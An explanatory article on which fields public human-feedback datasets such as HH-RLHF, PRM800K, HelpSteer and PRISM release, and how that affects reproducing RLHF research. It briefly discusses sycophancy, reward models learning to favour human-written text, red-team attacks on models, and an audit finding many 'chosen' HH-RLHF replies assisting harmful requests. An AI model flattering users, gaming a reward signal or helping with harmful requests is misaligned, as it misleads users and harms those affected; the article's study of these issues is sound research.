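# What human feedback datasets should release for alignment research to be reproducible

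## Feedback data, reward models and the meaning of reproduction

Human feedback data record people's judgments of what an AI system did: which of two answers they preferred, what score they gave an answer, or when they stopped a software agent and took over its task. Developers use these records to train and test models. The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that RLHF arose because nobody can write down a formula for success for many tasks, and a system can exploit loopholes in a badly written one. RLHF uses people's judgments to define the goal instead.

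Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, relies heavily on such records. A finding that a new model is more helpful or less harmful is often based on the preferences of a few dozen or a few hundred annotators. An annotator is the person, paid or volunteer, who makes the judgment. The user is the person who wrote the prompt or set the task, and is sometimes also the annotator. Outsiders can check such a finding only if the developer publishes the records, and which parts they need depends on the kind of check.

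### From one comparison to a trained model

OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) came with a public file of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. One of them starts with a driver who had been in a collision and asked a legal-advice forum how to get the other car's speed investigated. The post is the prompt, the text that calls for a response. An annotator saw two candidate summaries and picked one. Cut down to what a training program strictly needs, the record looks like this:

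| Part | Text (opening words) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "I had a car accident on friday, other party involved was speeding…" |
| Chosen | "we suspect other party involved of speeding when he hit me…" |
| Rejected | "car accident caused me 2-3m damage to my car…" |

"Chosen" means only that one summary beat the other. Nathan Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can still learn from the label even when every answer in the comparison is wrong.

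Thousands of such rows go into a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to give any response a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Suppose the reward model scores the first summary 1.5 and the second 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives a 73 per cent chance that an annotator picks the first summary. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent and a gap of 3 about 95. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first summary and 1.31 if they picked the second. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty across all the rows. Adding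 ten points to both scores would not change the probability or the penalty, because the formula uses only the gap.

In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour responses that score well. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. Developers train chat assistants in the same steps, using conversations instead of Reddit posts.

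Some developers skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization, as *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) does in all its experiments. The formula stays the same, but r now measures how much more likely the model in training is to write a response than its starting version was. Because the pairs train the final model directly, outsiders have no reward model to inspect, only the data and the result.

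The formula gives each response one score and has no term for who judged it, when, or under what instructions. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert traces the single score to a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. They proved that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if maximizing one number. Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on the framing of the question, and can be circular in complicated cases. Factors the formula leaves out can still affect the labels, and outsiders can study their influence only if the dataset records them.

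### Preference, rating and intervention datasets

The car-accident record belongs to a preference dataset, which shows which of two or more model responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Annotators often also indicate how strong their preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie option. Developers usually discard this extra detail before training and keep only which response was preferred.

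A rating dataset holds scores that people gave to single responses, on one or several scales. OpenAI's release also includes ratings. In one record, an annotator gave a summary of a newspaper story 5 for accuracy, 4 for coverage, 2 for coherence and 3 overall. Lambert describes how developers can turn ratings into preferences by pairing the best-scored response to a prompt with a lower-scored one. Preferences can't be turned back into ratings, because a pair shows only which response was better, not whether either was good.

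An intervention dataset records people interrupting, correcting or taking over from an AI agent while it works, for instance when a programmer stops a coding agent that is about to delete the wrong folder. Kaufmann and colleagues list corrections among ten types of feedback that RLHF covers, along with comparisons, numerical scores and free-text comments. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a comparison as a choice between two courses of action, a rating as one course of action with a number attached, and a correction as one course of action together with the change the person made to it. Interventions add a complication, because once the person steps in, nobody finds out what the agent would have done next.

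### The same record with its other fields

OpenAI's file contains far more about the car-accident comparison than three pieces of text. The table below lists the fields such a record could include, from what the annotator saw to the data's release terms, and shows what this one contains.

| Field | In OpenAI's record |
|---|---|
| Prompt and its origin | Full post, title, forum, post code |
| Both responses | Full text |
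| Who or what wrote each response | A model's internal name for one, "ref" for the other |
| Settings used to generate the responses | None |
| Instructions to the annotator | None |
| Individual votes | One choice |
| Strength of the preference | "Confidence" of 8 |
| Annotator's comments | A note on each summary |
| Annotator identifier | A code of 30 letters and digits |
| Annotator's background | None |
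| Date and time spent | A batch number only |
| Quality-control results, discarded labels | None |
| Use in training or testing | "train" |
| Consent and permitted uses | None |
| Version of the dataset | None |

In the authorship field, "ref" stands for the reference summary, which a person wrote, so here the annotator preferred a human's text to a model's. A reward model trained on many such pairs might learn to recognize human prose and score it highly regardless of how well it summarizes. Researchers with only the three-part version could not tell whether this had happened.

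Annotators wrote down how they understood each summary before they saw the original post, though they could edit these notes later. This annotator wrote "Unclear what happened" about the winning summary, so the chosen text had failed at the main purpose of a summary, at least on first reading. The confidence rating of 8 is hard to interpret because the file's documentation does not give the scale.

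Other projects do provide data for several of the empty rows. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the strength of preferences, describes MultiPref, a dataset with four individual votes on every comparison. Two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and each vote is listed with its strength and the time the annotator spent on it. If a project keeps only an aggregated label, such as the majority vote, a four-to-zero result looks the same as a three-to-one result.

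### Re-analysis, retraining and re-collection

Researchers disagree about what reproducing a result means. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, describe two camps that use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses, and a third that treats the words as synonyms. For feedback data, it is easier to describe what an outside researcher does than to rely on these terms.

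Re-analysis means running the original analysis again on the original data. It requires the least from a release, only the final labels and any fields the analysis sorted them by. Even these fields can be missing from the three-part record. OpenAI reported that its annotators preferred summaries from two of its models to the human-written ones. To recount those votes, an outsider needs the choices and the authorship field, but not the summaries themselves. Published figures also don't always match the published files. When Banerjee and colleagues looked up the size of a 2022 data collection to estimate its cost, the paper reported roughly 39,000 samples, while the public dataset contained roughly 45,000.

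Retraining means training a new reward model on the released data to check whether the reported result recurs. This requires the exact training data and splits, meaning which examples were used for training and which were held back for testing. OpenAI's files label every comparison "train", "valid1" or "valid2". The company used the "valid1" posts to choose between models, so it ran its final evaluations only on "valid2". Without these labels, someone could easily test a reward model on posts it was trained on.

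Small processing steps also affect reproducibility. For each comparison in MultiPref, *ResponseRank* drew one of the four votes at random as the training label and ignored ties, which made up about 26 per cent of the votes. Another team using the same dataset with a different random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws, would therefore train on different labels and a slightly different number of comparisons. Training itself is also subject to chance. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment by Pham and others in which sixteen identical training runs of one small network ended with accuracies from 8.6 to 99.0 per cent. That is an extreme case, but it means that a retraining should aim for a range of results, not a single figure. Retraining can succeed, as when *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the main pattern of OpenAI's summarization results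 from scratch and listed more than twenty implementation details.

Re-collection means gathering new judgments by the documented procedure to see whether the finding holds with other people. The old labels are used only for comparison. The new team needs the full procedure: the instructions and the screen the annotators saw, how the project recruited and paid them, and the rules for discarding labels. Written descriptions are often inadequate. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) recounts an attempt to repeat studies that predicted patient deaths, in which the original papers did not give enough detail to assemble comparable new data. The new team also has no standard method to use where the documentation is incomplete. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and judged it still unclear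 how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective questions.

Money is a smaller obstacle to collecting new comparisons than one might expect. Banerjee and colleagues put annotator pay at about $1.30 per comparison. At that rate, a new dataset the size of OpenAI's would cost around $84,000, though their figure comes from a different kind of task and summaries may well take longer to judge.

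Desai and colleagues hold that when checks disagree, the more demanding one should usually take precedence, so a finding that fails with new data is in doubt even if the old data still yield it. That seems right when the procedure is public, but otherwise a failure with new data is ambiguous, because the first finding may have been fragile or the second team may have unknowingly asked its annotators a different question.

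### Audits

An audit looks for faults in the data or the reward model, and a dataset can pass all three checks above and still fail an audit. If a group of annotators always picked the longer summary, re-analysis would give the same percentages, retraining would produce the same bias towards length, and new annotators under the same instructions might well repeat the habit. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) makes the general point that running the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, including any errors.

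Audits of public preference data do produce findings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) searched three public datasets for the causes of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and had 41,787 usable examples. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used source of human preferences produced clearly worse models than another, and that neither removing duplicates nor restricting the subject matter closed the gap.

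Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" more broadly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, to mean that independent experts verify a leading developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. They think publication alone is not enough for this, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. Auditors of feedback data can find some faults in a public file, but others show only in fields that a developer has good reason to withhold.

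### How much is open

Outsiders can seldom run the full set of checks on a current model. Lambert's book states that, as of 2026, no open model (one whose trained weights anyone can download) has fully open human preference data released with its collection methods. *Lecture 8* says instead that "very few open models" do. Both name Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best recent examples. For the closed models that most people use, *The future of open human feedback* (2025) observes that the leading laboratories collect most of the feedback and keep it private. According to Lambert, contracts with the firms that supply annotators often forbid release.

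Researchers therefore continue to use existing datasets. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues compared human and machine-made labels using four public human datasets, including another team's reformatted copy of OpenAI's 2020 dataset and a dataset that Anthropic described in 2022. Researchers can still re-analyse data of that age and retrain models on them. Methods, the subject of the second half of Lambert's statement, matter for collecting the data again. They also matter when a retrained model misbehaves, because without the annotation instructions an outsider cannot tell whether the annotators ignored what the developer asked for or did exactly that.

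## What the main public releases contain

Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, usually called HH-RLHF, has only two fields: the conversation the annotator preferred and the one they rejected. Google's 2023 DICES dataset records every annotator's age, gender, race and education, and how many milliseconds they spent on each conversation. Most public releases include more than HH-RLHF but less than DICES. Datasets for training reward models usually include a lot of information about the responses and very little about the annotators, while datasets for studying human judgment cover both. OpenAI's two training releases only partly fit this pattern.

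### Datasets for training reward models

To collect HH-RLHF, Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with its models and choose between two replies at each turn, so the annotators were also the users. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke harmful ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) counts 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each, and lists the median as unknown. The release has no annotator codes, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a handful of people did most of the work. Folder names show roughly which stage of model wrote the replies, but not which model wrote each one.

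Anthropic published a separate file of 38,961 "red-team" attacks, conversations in which a worker tried to make a model misbehave and then rated how well the attack had worked. This file is much more detailed, and each row has a code for the worker, the crowdwork platform they came from, their description of what they were attempting, and the size and type of the model they attacked.

OpenAI used its summary comparisons, the source of the car-accident record above, to train and test a reward model for summarization. In 2023 it released PRM800K, a rating dataset. Annotators read a model's step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. They produced about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI used the labels to train a reward model that scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final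 answer. Each row includes a code for the annotator, the time of submission, the total time spent and the reason the annotator stopped, such as having found an error. Two other fields mark the questions OpenAI used to screen new annotators and the quality-control items it gave to everyone. The same repository contains the instructions for both phases of the project.

OpenAssistant, released in 2023, contains about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. More than 13,000 volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations, then ranked and rated each other's work, to give open-source developers data for building a chat assistant. The public file includes each reply's place in the combined ranking and its average ratings, but omits the individual rankings and ratings. Its user IDs show who wrote each message but not who judged it.

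Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, call HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant the first generation of general-purpose preference datasets and rate the quality of both as poor, blaming weak models and limited checks on the annotators. Their employer, NVIDIA, has tried to do better with the HelpSteer series. For HelpSteer2 (2024), annotators first scored about 21,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and NVIDIA later added 9,125 comparisons. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The prompts come from two public collections of ChatGPT conversations, so here the user and the annotator are different people.

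The documentation page for NVIDIA's HelpSteer 3 shows complete sample rows. In one, a user asked for a JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence, and three annotators compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They gave −1, −3 and −2, each with a sentence or two of explanation, and the overall preference is the average, −2. The row doesn't include an annotator code, a time or a model name. Wang and colleagues list the 17 models that wrote the responses, but a reader of the file can't match them to rows.

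NVIDIA also selected which three votes appear in each row. It collected three to five votes per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. For HelpSteer2's comparisons, it had also published the unfiltered votes.

Annotators could not choose 0, "about the same", so the zeros in the overall column come from averaging and rounding. They can hide a majority preference. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, although two of the three annotators preferred the first response. An outsider can recover that majority from the individual votes.

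### Datasets for studying human judgment

PRISM (2024) links people's feedback to information about who they are. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to 21 language models, scoring the replies on a sliding scale. Zhang and colleagues count 27,172 comparisons in the dataset, with a median of 19 per participant. In one row of *prism alignment*, a copy of the data on the hosting site Hugging Face, a participant asks "What can you do about the inequality of wealth?" and the reply from one of Google's older models suggests making it illegal for corporations to own most of the wealth. The row gives the model's exact name, the participant's marks for qualities such as fluency and factuality, a comment asking for shorter blocks of text, and the conversation's date (22 November 2023) and length (401 seconds).

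DICES focuses more narrowly on how different people judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 annotators each judged the same 350 conversations, for a total of 43,050 sets of ratings. In the larger part, dozens of annotators judged each of 990 conversations. Because many people from known groups judged the same items, researchers can compare the groups directly.

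The Allen Institute for AI made MultiPref (2024) for research on how labels from experts, crowdworkers and AI models differ. It has about 10,000 comparisons. Besides the votes described earlier, the file includes annotator codes, the names of both models and the reasons annotators selected from a list. It records whether each annotator was in the expert or the ordinary group, but not their age or country.

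Meta's Community Alignment (Zhang et al.) is the largest of this group, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose one of four responses at each turn and explained their choice in 44 per cent of cases. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Having this many conversations per person makes Community Alignment useful as a training dataset too, for models that adapt to one person's tastes.

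All the dataset's responses came from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues had found that 21 leading models gave culturally similar answers to everyday prompts, so people with unusual values had no response that suited them. They therefore told one model to write several responses together "that represent diverse values". The paper includes the exact prompt, which anyone repeating the collection would need, since using the same model would not be enough to reproduce the choices people had.

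Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people each judged, which is more annotators per prompt than earlier preference datasets had. Zhang and colleagues overstate its novelty when they call it the first preference dataset in which several annotators judged the same prompt, because MultiPref already had four votes on every comparison and HelpSteer3-Preference had up to three.

### Votes from public websites

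Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote. The votes produce a widely followed leaderboard. In July 2025, LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 conversations with votes, most of them recent, in more than 100 languages. Visitors could choose either model, a tie, or "both bad". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a reformatted version, has 128,287 items and 53 models. It scores "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss, so the original is a better source for studying cases where both models failed.

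The file has a session code, which links the votes in one continuous conversation, and the position of each vote in that session, but no code that links a visitor's votes from one day to the next. About 70 per cent of votes are the first in their session, and the longest session reached 118 votes. After each vote, the site brings in two new models and gives both the winning reply as context. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Without the position field, an outsider could mistake an effect of the website's design for a change in people's preferences.

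The 2025 file also contains less than 0.2 per cent of the more than 82 million votes that Arena had collected across all its leaderboards by June 2026. Arena's research posts up to November 2026 include a newer public dataset, from April 2026, but it contains the history of the leaderboards without the votes used to compute them.

The French government runs a similar but much more open site for French speakers, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). By February 2026 it had 104 models and more than 250,000 votes. Its purpose is to supply training and test data in a language that most datasets neglect. Three linked datasets hold the conversations, the votes on whole conversations and the reactions to single messages. Visitors need no account, and the site collects no identifiers beyond short-term session codes. Termignon and colleagues accept that this limits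 what anyone can learn about the voters, in return for making the site easier to use.

The French data come under an open government licence, but users may not train on the responses of proprietary models and some open ones, only analyse them. An outsider can therefore recount the votes on those responses but can't legally use the responses to retrain a model.

### The fields side by side

The sizes above are in different units. A judgment in PRM800K covers one line of a mathematical solution, while one in DICES covers a whole conversation and several questions about it. Each choice among four responses in Community Alignment yields three chosen–rejected pairs, so its 233,319 choices could become almost 700,000 training rows. In HelpSteer3-Preference, by contrast, a single row reflects the judgments of up to three people.

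In the table's columns from individual votes to model names, "yes" means that every row of the data file has the field. "Partly" means that only some rows have it or that the file gives only a coarse version, such as a session code instead of an annotator code. The instructions may be in the file's documentation or in a paper.

| Release | Main purpose | Individual votes | Annotator identifier | Background | Date or duration | Written reasons | Quality-control flags | Model names | Instructions | Licence |
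|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Training | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI summaries | Training | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| PRM800K | Training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAssistant | Training | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Human-written | Yes | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | Training | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
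| HelpSteer3-Preference | Training | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic red-team file | Study | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| PRISM | Study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DICES | Study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| MultiPref | Study | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
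| Community Alignment | Study and training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arena 140k | Leaderboard | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| compar:IA | Open data in French | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

HH-RLHF is marked "partly" for individual votes because each pair reflects one person's choice, but the dataset omits the strength of the preference and doesn't link choices to one another. OpenAI's summaries are marked "no" for licence because the data file itself contains no terms of use.

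### Why training data leave out the annotators

The background column divides the releases most clearly. None of the six pure training datasets has any information on the individual annotators, while all five with a study purpose have at least some. Thirteen datasets are too few to draw statistical conclusions. The study datasets are mostly newer than HH-RLHF, but age can't fully explain the difference, because HelpSteer3-Preference appeared after PRISM and DICES and still has neither backgrounds nor annotator codes.

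Anthropic's two files make the best comparison because they share a publisher and a release year. In the documentation, Anthropic recommends the HH-RLHF comparisons for training reward models. It advises against training on the red-team file, which is meant for understanding how people attack models and which attacks succeed. Only the red-team file includes worker codes, so Anthropic evidently could publish such codes and did so where it expected researchers to need them.

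The deeper reason seems to be that NVIDIA and Meta differ on what a label measures. NVIDIA's guidelines define correctness, coherence and helpfulness, with a description for each score. Annotators who apply them well should reach similar answers, so it makes sense that Wang and colleagues treat large disagreement as a sign of a bad question or a careless reading and remove it. It also hardly matters who gave a label if any competent person would give the same one. Meta told the annotators of Community Alignment to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". Disagreement in that dataset is therefore a finding, but it is hard to interpret without knowing something about who disagreed.

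HelpSteer3-Preference shows high agreement between annotators, but NVIDIA measured it after filtering out the votes and comparisons with the most disagreement. Although this filtering is reasonable for NVIDIA's purposes, it removes the evidence an outsider would need to test that choice. To find out whether two groups of annotators read the guidelines differently, a researcher would need the votes NVIDIA dropped and some way to tell the groups apart.

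PRM800K is a partial exception. Mathematical steps are right or wrong, so on this reasoning OpenAI had little need to say who judged them. Yet the file includes annotator codes, times and quality-control flags, and it is the only release in the table with a "yes" for the flags. OpenAI probably needed these fields to run the project and left them in the public version. It collected the labels in successive rounds, screened its annotators with a fixed set of questions and kept checking them against known answers. Outsiders can use the fields to judge how careful each annotator was. PRM800K has no information on annotators' backgrounds, which would not have helped with that. OpenAI's earlier summaries partly fit this pattern, with annotator codes but no flags.

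Some developers may never have known who cast each vote. Two outside firms, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference. NVIDIA knew something about these annotators, since Wang and colleagues publish the share from each country, but perhaps only the firms could connect a vote to a person. On the public websites, asking visitors to identify themselves would put many of them off and create privacy risks.

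There is also little demand for more detail from people who train on the data, since they need little of each row. NVIDIA's own loader, in *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, reads only the prompt, the two responses and the overall preference. It marks the first response as "chosen" if the preference is negative and the second if it is positive. It discards the strength of the preference, the individual votes and the explanations. When the preference is 0, it enters the first response as both chosen and rejected, so the gap between the two scores is always zero and the model can learn nothing from the row. Wang and colleagues left such rows out when they trained their reward models.

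### HH-RLHF in a 2026 training recipe

Old datasets still matter because developers still use them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a public base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, using only open components and public data. The last stage used RLHF to make the model's final answers concise, helpful and harmless. The team considered three public preference datasets as a source of prompts for this stage: Arena's, HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF.

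They first removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise faulty responses, then scored the remaining responses with an open reward model from Skywork. The table gives the average scores.

| Dataset | Original examples | Examples kept | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Length of chosen, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
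| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

Chang and colleagues warn against comparing scores between datasets because the scores have no common zero. HH-RLHF performed best of the three candidates, although its responses are plainly short and dated and it looks like the weakest. With HelpSteer3's harder prompts, the reward model could not score the new answers reliably, and the model got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. HH-RLHF also made the model worse at first, most visibly at coding, until the team applied the filter. The final run used the remaining 75,815 prompts. On one benchmark of open-ended requests, the model's win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent for hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent for creative writing.

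The final stage used only the prompts from HH-RLHF. Rufus-Air generated new answers to them and the Skywork model scored those answers, so the choices that Anthropic's workers made in 2022 did not directly affect its training. Rufus-Air therefore avoids some of the dataset's faults, such as careless votes. Chang and colleagues used the old responses and labels only to examine the dataset beforehand.

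Amazon trained its model on prompts from HH-RLHF, which does not include annotator codes. The workers who voted in HH-RLHF also wrote the prompts, so these codes would have identified who wrote each prompt. An auditor has no more information than in 2022 about whether a few workers wrote most of the 75,815 prompts, or what Anthropic had asked them to write about. Even repeating the filter is difficult, because Chang and colleagues start from 112,052 examples, while Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 in the full dataset. Anyone following the recipe first has to work out which part of HH-RLHF was used.

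## Prompts, responses and instructions to annotators

Anthropic's paper on HH-RLHF provides some information that the data file lacks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that when they reviewed their crowdworkers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of the data. Outsiders still can't tell which conversations those people produced.

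The paper also reproduces some of the instructions to annotators. To interpret a vote, an outsider has to know the prompt, where the responses came from, how annotators saw them on screen, which answers annotators could give, and what the developer had asked them to look for.

### Where the prompts came from

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on 26,584 prompts from OpenAI's customers and 6,623 written by contractors. The customers had typed theirs into a web page for trying out earlier InstructGPT models. People write differently for different models. An InstructGPT customer might ask for a story about a bear at the beach, while a GPT-3 customer might start a numbered list of baby names for the model to continue.

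Direct requests probably favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. Without a record of each prompt's origin, nobody could have run this check, and a critic could have attributed the whole result to the choice of prompts.

Outsiders also need to know whether the annotator wrote the prompt. Anthropic's workers judged replies to their own messages, while OpenAI's contractors mostly judged replies to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people wanted. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the same person should write the prompts and judge the replies, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them. Annotators who favour agreeable answers may be enjoying the flattery if they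 wrote the prompts themselves, but that explanation is much less likely if someone else did.

Developers also influence what annotators write about. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular workers a list of ideas, which included asking the model whether it had a family and trying nonsense questions, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta. The topic counts in HH-RLHF therefore partly reflect Anthropic's suggestions, which matters to anyone using them to learn what people want from a chatbot.

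### Which model wrote each response, and how

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF in three stages. The first produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, all of responses from a single early model. The second produced 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. In this stage, the system usually generated 16 candidate responses and used an early reward model to select the best. The third stage added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from newer models, which Anthropic updated about once a week.

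Anthropic's final reward model predicted the annotators' choices correctly 74 per cent of the time in the first stage, 70 in the second and 67 in the third. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better replies, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Someone who didn't know which models wrote the replies could easily conclude that the annotators had become careless. The stages also complicate comparisons between the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset, because almost all the red-team replies came from the oldest model.

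Some of the "model" responses include edits by workers. In the third stage, some workers could edit a reply, and Anthropic stored the edited text as the winner and the original as the loser. These edits affected less than 10 per cent of that stage, but they carry the same risk as the human-written summaries in OpenAI's data.

Sampling settings matter too. A language model draws each next word at random from likely candidates, and a setting called top-p removes the least likely ones. Bai and colleagues found smaller gaps between models than in their earlier study. They thought this was mainly because they had stopped using top-p, though their workforce had also changed. An outsider who repeats such a comparison with different settings may therefore find a different gap in quality between the models.

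Text placed before the user's message, now usually called a system prompt, can have a larger effect. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 an introductory text with examples of how to follow instructions, the figure fell to 71 per cent. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find that text, and a longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

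The responses shown to annotators also limit which preferences their votes can reveal, which is why Meta had a model write varied ones for Community Alignment. If every reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, nobody can vote for a religious one. Zhang and colleagues, who give that example, tested this by pairing PRISM's prompts with different sets of responses. An AI judge picked the response closest to a given set of values, such as traditional ones, and they trained models on its picks. Models trained on picks from PRISM's original responses beat their starting versions at a rate close to chance, while those trained on picks from responses written to differ from one another won around 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

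The prompts and the judge were the same, so the difference came from the responses. The judge made mistakes and also scored the final models, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But a researcher who had only the votes could have concluded that the annotators didn't hold the values in question, when they'd had no chance to express them.

### What annotators saw and could answer

Suppose annotators pick the left-hand response 55 per cent of the time when they have no preference. If a developer always puts its new model on the left, the model will win 55 per cent of comparisons against an identical copy. Shuffling the positions solves this, but outsiders can confirm it was done only if the dataset records which side each response was on. The common "chosen" and "rejected" format omits that information.

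Formatting causes a similar problem. Annotators may have voted for a response's layout if the screen rendered its headings and bullet points, whereas in raw text they would have seen only stray asterisks. A finding that people prefer lists could therefore reverse depending on the display. Lambert writes that the effects of subtle interface changes are "not well-studied", and gives the example that users can take a fast answer from a reasoning model as a sign of low intelligence.

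The number of responses shown together matters for retraining. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 possible pairs per ranking, and pairs from the same ranking largely repeat the same information. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, its reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. OpenAI avoided this by keeping each ranking's pairs together. Someone who retrained on a file that didn't show which pairs belonged together would probably get the same overfitting and might blame the labels.

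The answer options given to annotators can change a study's main result. Suppose 36 annotators prefer model A, 24 prefer model B and 40 call it a tie. Model A's win rate is 60 per cent if the analyst drops the ties and 56 per cent if each tie counts as half a win. If the 40 meant that both responses were bad, that is a more important finding than the win rate. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models reflect the views of particular communities, uses a single "tie" option for responses that are equally good or equally bad, so its labels don't distinguish the two cases. OpenAI encouraged its contractors to mark ties, then dropped the ties before training.

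Anthropic's eight-point scale had no option for a tie. Anthropic told helpfulness workers to press one of the two middle buttons if the replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems, and left those votes out of the dataset. This removed some pairs in which both replies were bad, but the buttons measure how far apart two replies are in quality, not how bad they are. If one reply explains how to commit a burglary in detail and the other explains it vaguely, a careful worker will record a strong preference, and the pair will stay in the dataset.

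### The audit of HH-RLHF's harmlessness data

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happened. They believe theirs was the first external audit of a preference dataset. Anthropic had asked red-team workers to pick the more harmful of two replies, without defining harm. The reply labelled "chosen" in this part of the file is therefore the one the worker did not pick.

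The auditors read 400 conversations to work out categories, then labelled a random sample of about 4,200 of the 42,000 "chosen" replies. They accepted the workers' ideas of what was harmful and looked at how the model had responded.

| Category | What the "chosen" reply did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Failed to answer: nonsense, repetition or confusion | 44.5% |
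| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

In one of the harmful cases, the assistant agreed to help someone pay an illegal immigrant off the books and recommended places to buy a slave. In one of the failures, a worker asked for a list of perverse words and the assistant replied with the unfilled placeholder "<one of the words from the list>".

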